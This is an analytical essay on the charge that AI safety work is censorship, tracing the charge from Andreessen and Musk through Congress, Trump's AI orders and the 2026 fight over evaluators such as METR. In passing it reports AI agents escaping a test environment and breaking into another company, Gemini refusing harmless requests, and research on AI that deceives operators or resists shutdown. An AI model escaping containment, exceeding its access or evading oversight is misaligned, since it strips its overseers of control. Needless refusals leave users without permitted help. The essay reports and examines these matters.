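Later that December, Musk attacked "training AI to be woke", which he equated with training it to lie. Critics came to use "woke AI" for systems they believed companies had trained or instructed to favour progressive opinions. In a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, Musk said he was considering a rival called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking A.I.", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had already incorporated xAI that March, and the company released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

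Musk's complaint differed from Andreessen's. Musk had helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared that people would lose control of advanced AI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He thought a machine that had learned to lie for political reasons would be dangerous, so he saw woke AI as a failure of safety, whereas Andreessen thought safety was the excuse for making AI woke. Both men could denounce the same chatbot, but they disagreed completely about whether AI might kill people.

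### The slippery slope

Andreessen set out his reasoning in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on a16z's website. By then he no longer used all his terms interchangeably. He wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had called their subject "AI safety", and that a newer group worried about hate speech and misinformation had partly taken over the movement under the name "AI alignment". This history is doubtful, because researchers worried about losing control of AI had long used "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. He rejected the two concerns for different reasons. He called the fear of extinction a "category error", arguing that AI is code and has no goals of its own. He accused only the people worried about harmful speech of censorship, calling them "thought police".

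He granted that every country bans some content, and that nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argued that once a company has a system for restricting even the worst material, officials and activists will demand that it restrict more and more. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability," he wrote. As evidence, he cited a decade of social media, which he had watched from a "front row seat".

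Twitter's history supports a weaker version of this. FBI agents ended up reporting jokes, and Twitter ended up using a rule against hacked material to block a newspaper story. But Twitter turned down more government requests than it granted, and companies have loosened their rules as well as tightened them. Musk restored many banned accounts, and in January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States while Andreessen sat on its board. If new owners and new politics can reverse the slide, it isn't inevitable, though it is still a tendency to guard against.

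Andreessen expected the fight over AI to matter far more than the one over social media because AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world". Fortune noted that he gave no specific example of AI censorship. OpenAI did stop ChatGPT from answering prompts that focused on hateful, violent or adult content, but the essay cited no case in which such limits had suppressed a lawful opinion.

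In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also through a16z. In a section headed "The Enemy", he described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed the names it had gone by. They included "existential risk", meaning the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, along with "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". A few lines later he named "speech control and thought control" as another enemy. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) found the case for AI's benefits powerful, especially in medicine, but thought the "literal enemies list" spoiled it. The list made a weaker case for the charge against AI safety than the June essay had, because Andreessen again put content moderators and people who worry about extinction into a single campaign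 without arguing that they belonged together.

### The Gemini images

The June essay lacked an example, but one appeared in February 2024. Users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of historical figures and got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and American founders of the wrong race. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It also said the model had become much more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests.

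Andreessen used these pictures as his main evidence that December in an interview with Bari Weiss, one of the original Twitter Files writers. He said AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning, and "it's 100% intentional. That's how you get black George Washington at Google." He argued that AI companies had watched social media companies build such a machine over a decade and decided to "do it up front". UnHerd (2024), which reported the interview, also quotes him as saying that political control of AI is "a thousand times more dangerous" than control of social media, and perhaps a million times.

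If Google's account is right, he was partly correct about intent. Someone at Google decided, without consulting or telling users, that pictures of people should be diverse, but nobody meant to misrepresent the eighteenth century. Google has strong commercial reasons not to look ridiculous, and it withdrew the feature within weeks of its launch. The episode is good evidence that a company can build a political preference into a product without foreseeing the consequences. But preventing catastrophe played no part in Google's explanation, so the episode is poor evidence about AI safety in that sense.

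Andreessen also told Weiss that AI companies had hired many of the people who once moderated social media, and MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign group, repeated the claim with approval. The claim has some basis. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, ran trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023. His move shows a professional link between the two kinds of moderation, but one senior hire does not establish how many others followed, or that they brought a political programme with them.

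The interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, appeared in The Free Press, which Weiss founded. The introduction disclosed that Andreessen and his wife were "small, seed investors" in the publication. It also reported that he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump and had spent about half his time at Trump's Florida club since the election. He invests in AI companies that would bear the cost of regulation. These ties gave readers good reason to want a second opinion, though they don't make his argument wrong.

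### How slanted are chatbots?

Researchers can test the complaint about bias. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested it in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers, collecting about 180,000 assessments. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. They judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. The models from xAI, the company Musk founded as an alternative to woke AI, were judged the second most slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

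This is substantial support for the critics, since even people who shared the models' apparent politics noticed it. But the researchers measured how answers seemed to readers, not whether the answers were true. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, makes this objection in a 2025 letter to AI companies, arguing that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias". The objection has some force on questions like whether vaccines cause autism, but much less on the death penalty or the right level of taxes, where the facts do not settle the answer. Markey also quotes Grok's statement that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", but this is weak evidence because chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable.

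In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested whether models help opposing political sides equally well. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making the same request from opposing sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used a Claude model as the judge, though it ranked two competitors' models above Claude.

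The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can write an equally good essay for either side when asked and still lean left when it answers in its own voice. The companies have since replaced all these models, so the rankings are out of date, but Grok's place in the first study is still informative. If a model from a company whose owner campaigns against progressive bias still gave left-leaning answers, much of the slant probably comes from the text that all these models learn from and from common training methods. It would then be wrong to attribute all of it to the politics of the safety staff, as Andreessen did when he said that what users experience is "overwhelmingly" intentional.

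### Congress takes it up

In 2023, the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government heard testimony from Taibbi and Shellenberger. The committee and subcommittee first connected AI with censorship in February 2024, in a report on the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF's Track F grant programme had funded work on trust in online communication. In 2021 it gave twelve teams $750,000 each, and the next year it gave six of them another $5 million each. The report focused on four projects that had received $13 million in total, and called their products "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools".

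WiseDex, the University of Michigan flagging tool on Shellenberger's list of grants, fits that description best. The other projects mostly offered people information. The University of Wisconsin's tool was for reporters and health officials, and Michael Wagner, a member of the team, told The College Fix, a conservative campus news site, that "our project censors exactly no one." The non-profit Meedan let Asian American users send in doubtful messages and get fact-checks back.

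The committee's documents were more embarrassing on other points. According to the report, some researchers in the field privately conceded that the work was political and a form of censorship. Notes from planning sessions included advice to grant holders to stress that their work was "non-ideological" and to "use sports metaphors" with the press. People discussed a blacklist of media outlets, and at least one Michigan researcher objected. Three senior Democrats on the House science committee called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and said the researchers, some of them students, had received death threats. In their statement (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), they did not dispute any particular document.

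The documents prove that the government paid for software that could help platforms remove lawful posts, and that officials worried about how this looked. They do not show that any platform removed a post because of the software. They also have little to do with AI safety, because AI in these projects was a tool for moderating what people wrote, while Andreessen was complaining about limits on what AI could write.

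The subcommittee moved to that second subject in December 2024 with the report *Censorship's Next Frontier*. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, presents the two reports as one story in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. In her account, Americans pay for an AI censorship regime while the government tries to control the technology. A Senate Commerce Committee paper made the connection with Twitter explicit. It called CISA "an unaccountable censorship agency", said that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were now turning to AI, and told members of Congress to remember CISA before creating any new AI agency.

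The evidence in the December report included the Biden administration's published policies, such as its 2023 executive order on AI and its calls for companies to prevent biased outputs and "algorithmic discrimination". The policies show that the administration openly wanted companies to change how their systems behaved. Some of the changes involved decisions about loans and jobs, but a request to reduce a chatbot's biased outputs does concern speech, and a company that expects regulation may find it hard to ignore. Public policy papers cannot show whether anyone threatened a company.

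In March 2025, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing AI content, covering January 2020 to January 2025, according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The headline refers to subpoenas, but the committee's own release, which the Benton Institute reproduces, describes letters. The release says the committee was examining "how and to what extent" officials had coerced or colluded with the companies, which assumes that they had. The letters are requests for evidence and don't establish whether officials did so.

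MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) does not list xAI among the recipients of the document requests. Musk was then working for the Trump administration, and leaving out his company made the inquiry look less even-handed than an inquiry on this subject should. A year later, Jordan wrote to ten technology companies, including xAI, about pressure from European governments (House Judiciary Committee, 2026).

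### From chatbots to censors

Andreessen and the committee's Republicans rely on three premises: that chatbots will become a main source of information, that whoever sets the limits on a chatbot controls speech, and that safety teams set those limits. If all three are true, safety teams are in effect censors, and more powerful ones than Twitter's.

The prediction about chatbots has held up well. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and people who ask a chatbot a question often get one answer where a search engine would give them ten links. But Andreessen's "control layer" would also require people to have little choice of system. At present they can switch between several companies' chatbots or download a model and run it themselves. The danger he describes is greater when a school, hospital or government office chooses the system for them.

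The claim that "censoring AI = censoring people" is false as it stands. Twitter stopped a person from reaching an audience when it deleted their post, but a user whose chatbot declines to write a joke can still write it and publish it anywhere. The critics have a stronger case when they worry about influence over what people believe. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. One hidden edit had altered what a chatbot told a very large number of people about politics. As with Twitter's secret visibility filters, users could not see the rule, and most such edits would be far less obvious than this one. The incident also shows that whoever runs the system has this power, whatever their politics.

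The premise about safety teams is the weakest. Executives, lawyers, product managers, advertisers' preferences, the training text and the contractors who rate answers all affect what a chatbot will say. Some of the staff who write the rules have "safety" in their job titles, but many others with that word in their titles have no role in what the chatbot says, because companies use it for at least three kinds of work.

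### Three kinds of work under one name

Limits on opinion govern how a chatbot talks about abortion, race or a politician, and whether it will write something offensive. The charge of censorship is best supported against these limits, and the Gemini images fall in this category.

Some refusals concern dangerous requests, such as how to make a nerve agent or break into a power station's computers. A rule against giving such help can apply to everyone regardless of politics, and it resembles the restrictions that Andreessen himself accepted in June 2023. But a clumsy filter also blocks biology students and security engineers. A company could also use the rule to suppress unwelcome opinions by stretching the meaning of "harm" to include them, so the critics are right to want the rules published.

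Researchers who work on loss of control study whether an AI system might deceive its operators, resist being shut down or pursue goals nobody gave it. They test for such behaviour and try to train it away or detect it. This work does not require a view on what users may read or write, so it is not censorship, even if the fear of losing control is exaggerated, as Andreessen thinks.

Some people who worried about losing control of AI predicted the confusion. Effective altruists argued about it in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Their movement tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and many of its members fund or do AI-safety work. One side of the dispute warned that companies were calling their content filters "safety" when the filters were mainly meant to protect the companies from lawsuits and bad publicity. They expected users who met pointless refusals to conclude that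 the whole field was about policing language. They also warned that filters could give false reassurance, because blocking a model's harmful output does not make the model itself better controlled. They proposed that companies admit when they were limiting their own liability, and use separate names for reducing bias and preventing catastrophe.

Others in the movement were unconvinced. They pointed out that calling filters censorship does not explain what is wrong with stopping a program from producing slurs or threats, and that pranksters had already tricked one automated account into threatening people. They thought that wrongly blocking a machine's sentence was much less serious than wrongly blocking a person's. They also doubted that filters had caused the field's image problem, because researchers concerned with bias and researchers concerned with extinction had been arguing in public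 for years. These are good answers to the claim that filters are wrong, but they barely address the warning about names, and within months Andreessen had declared the terms identical.

Work on preventing an AI catastrophe and work on controlling what chatbots say share a technique, so better names would not have separated them entirely. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about losing control of advanced AI, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. People trying to prevent a catastrophe thus helped give companies a practical way to shape the opinions a chatbot expresses. Those opinions depend on the raters and on what the company tells them to prefer.

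## What has the charge done to AI-safety institutions, and does it fit them?

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. This ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share their safety-test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal and said that AI development would instead be "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Masnick (2026) recounts in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had discussed the promise with Trump at dinner.

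### The measures of 2025

On January 23 Trump signed a second order, which made it national policy to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not define the bias or set a test for it. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days. A desire for fewer rules could explain nearly all of the order, without any reference to the Twitter Files.

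Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller version in Paris on February 11, at the latest of the international summits that had begun in November 2023 with a meeting about safety. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said. He argued that American AI should remain the world's standard, that heavy regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool of "authoritarian censorship", and that workers should benefit. Censorship was one of several concerns, including European regulation and competition with China. The speech imposed no requirements, though the United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

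The new policy reached the US AI Safety Institute within weeks. The Biden administration had set up the institute in 2023 inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for skills such as hacking and biology under voluntary agreements, and had no power to block a release. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside research partners and added a request for work on "reducing ideological bias".

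On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", but gave no example of the institute censoring anything. Its work closest to the subject of speech was research on detecting and labeling AI-generated content.

The renamed center kept testing AI models. Lutnick told it to look for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, much as the old institute had done, and added foreign AI systems and foreign regulation to its duties. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The staff tested the models' security and also counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which was four times as often as American models did. The center was thus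 grading chatbots on their political content, even though Lutnick had justified the renaming as a stand against censorship. There are good reasons, however, to want this information about software from a country that does censor its chatbots.

The charge had the most influence on the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. Its main example was a model that had changed the race of historical figures, plainly a reference to Gemini. Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle partly by disclosing the model's instructions and documentation.

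A government may choose what it buys, and disclosure is a sensible answer to the complaint about hidden rules. But companies seldom train a separate model for one customer, so the terms of a federal contract can affect the models other customers get. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of a "dogma", which is odd in a rule about neutrality. The order does not restrict tests for dangerous capabilities. Of the four measures, it is the only one that would make little sense without the charge of censorship.

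### The institute moves closer to the White House

By October 2026 the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's instruction that agencies call AI "super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to that report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the center.

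In November the Associated Press found that officials at the U.S. center for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

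The theory of a censorship-industrial complex probably isn't to blame for all of this. By 2026 the administration had other strong reasons to want control over AI testing, since the models had become good at breaking into computers. But the loss of published results still matters to the censorship charge, because outsiders can no longer check whether a federal tester is measuring danger or opinion.

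### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

The argument over private evaluators began in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread of warnings that drew 173 million views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to "pace" the most advanced AI, and proposals to place outside evaluators inside the companies gained support.

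David Sacks was the best-known opponent. He had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down if they were worried, but he objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the public alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic."

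None of these familiar arguments against regulation depends on censorship, but one that Sacks added on September 18 does. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) wrote that during earlier "media-generated panics" over Russia and Covid, social media companies had created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives and dissidents. He said these teams had worked with left-wing non-profits to get around the First Amendment until Musk "exposed the whole game in the Twitter Files". Now, he wrote, the plan was to "embed unfireable EA minders inside every AI company", who would run to the press and win praise as whistleblowers if they did not get their way. A user of the conservative forum Free Republic copied the post the next day, with a link to the original on X.

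The history is wrong in one respect and exaggerated in others. Twitter had a trust and safety team years before either episode, mainly to deal with abuse and fraud. The files showed non-profits sending the company lists of posts, but not that this amounted to a system for evading the Constitution. Sacks was also adapting his own earlier idea. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI, citing research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt on hundreds of groups with a few shared donors.

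Three days after the post, Mike Benz's Foundation for Freedom Online published its own version, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a self-reinforcing system in which philanthropists pay for journalism about AI risks, safety groups interpret the alarming incidents, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give those groups more power.

Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism, the movement behind many of these groups. The department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) attributes the attacks partly to a wish to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China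 and hurting a stock market lifted by AI shares if development slowed. The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. A *Politico* poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

### What evaluators look for

The critics' main target was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR says it studies whether developers "are on track to lose control" of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Its staff measure how difficult a task an agent can complete, from small software edits to AI research. More recently, they have studied whether agents take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them.

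METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out a method in which an assessor examines a company's internal incidents and asks whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The assessor also asks whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The assessor can do all of this without knowing how the model answers questions about abortion or vaccines. METR's staff judge whether a program can break out of a test environment, which is a different task from the Twitter moderators' job of judging what people had said.

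The foundation replies that whoever defines "safe" and "aligned" will gain influence over "what these tools say and who can access them". It is right about access, because people lose the use of a model if evaluators' findings lead a company or a government to hold it back. To influence what the tools say, evaluators would have to start scoring opinions, and METR's published methods give no sign of that. But the word "aligned" is vague enough for somebody to try, which is a reason to specify what an evaluator may examine before giving it any legal role.

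### From disinformation to AI safety

The foundation's evidence that people moved from one field to the other is mainly the career of Aviv Ovadya, a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund, where the Hamilton 68 dashboard originated. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to either banning Trump or restoring his account. They included delaying his posts by seven days and having experts review them. People might also have had to watch instructional material and answer questions about it before reading posts that broke the rules. In May 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

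This is a real connection, and the quiz for readers deserved the criticism. The OpenAI programme also dealt with speech, since its suggested questions included how a chatbot should handle public figures and disputed views. But it concerned what chatbots say, and Ovadya's role in it isn't evidence about people who test whether an AI agent can hack a company. The foundation's charges against METR are different. It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither objection shows a background in content moderation. Dave Willner, who worked on Facebook's rules before joining OpenAI's trust and safety team, is a better example of the move Sacks described, but he too worked on chatbot content.

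### Money, friends and a marriage

The critics have a stronger case when they say that the AI-safety field is small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in was married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field had always been close-knit, and that people from the laboratories were well suited to judge what models can do.

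Both replies are reasonable, but the second explains the ties without removing the problem. American auditing rules would generally bar an accountant, however honest, from auditing a public company while married to one of its directors. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, a policy that a future review of OpenAI would test.

METR depends on donations. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as two sources close to effective altruism: Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also receives money from the UK government's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office,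 which helps enforce the EU's AI law. Anyone who thought public money made Stanford's researchers suspect could fairly ask about that contract.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, traces the same donors further. About 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits helped to organise it, and one of their leaders had been a director at Longview, which once received $17.9 million from the foundation of the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Wang shows that many of the people asking for a slowdown knew each other and drew on the same money, which is useful to know but also true of most successful campaigns. The charge that they premeditated the public reaction is much harder to support,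 because the campaigners did not arrange for OpenAI's agents to break into another company, and some of the links consist only of an account on an effective altruism web forum.

Some people worried about AI draw the opposite conclusion from the same ties. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them. Sacks feared minders whom companies could not fire, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has more reason to fear being shut out.

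### How much power does an evaluator have?

For now, METR has very little formal power over the companies it evaluates. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence for its first report on the risks of AI agents inside the companies. METR said when it released the report that it had given each company a private version, and that it could publish only the non-public evidence the companies approved.

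The administration has used far more power itself. By Masnick's account, it forced Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, made OpenAI limit the release of GPT 5.6, and pressed Meta to submit its models for review. Masnick is a fierce critic of Trump and the investors who backed him, but he is right that this resembles what those investors accused Biden of planning. Government officials came closer than METR did to the feared outcome in which a few unaccountable people decide which AI the public may use.

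There is still a good case for worrying about the power evaluators could gain. If Congress made an evaluator's approval a condition of releasing a model, a few dozen people with the same donors, friends and theory of the danger could keep a product from millions of users. Voters could not remove them, and a company that thought them mistaken might have nowhere to appeal. Large companies could withstand the delay better than small ones. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, so conservatives would have some reason to doubt that such a group understood their concerns. This is the ordinary case against giving public authority to a private body, and it does not depend on anyone censoring anything. The usual remedies are published standards, a choice of evaluators and a right of appeal.

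Other outside evaluators are possible. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Even some people who distrusted METR accepted that someone outside a company should look at its models.

### Who promoted the backlash?

The critics of AI safety had financial backers too, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. The most active accounts included the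 White House, Andreessen's firm a16z and political groups with industry ties, such as Leading the Future.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he belongs to one of the camps he describes. He admits that safety groups are also well funded and that some of the loudest critics had no known link to the industry. His counts show that people with money at stake spread the message. They are weaker evidence of coordination, since a widely discussed resignation would have prompted both sides to react at once. And because he searched for accounts that pushed this message, his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all sceptics had such ties. Wang's investigation is critical of the safety side instead, but it has much the same weakness.

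### The accord and its auditors

On September 29, eleven days after Sacks's post, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

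Sacks welcomed the accord, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks's support was consistent with his earlier objection to evaluators whom outsiders imposed and companies could not dismiss, because the accord lets the companies choose. But he had also warned that outside safety reviewers would become a new layer of censors, and the accord asked for outside reviewers. He seems to have objected more to who the reviewers were and who appointed them than to outside review itself.

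The administration then became firmer. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the White House announced that the six companies would each form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By the end of January 2027, they were to have minimum standards for their internal controls and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dystopian, among the vice chairs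 at the meeting.

The controls are about what AI systems do. The White House wants them to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is very close to what METR studies, and neither concerns political opinions.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The word "hire" may also matter, because METR does not take money from AI companies and could not accept a paid audit without giving up the practice it cites as a safeguard of its independence. A commercial firm could take the job, but the company it was auditing would be paying its fee.
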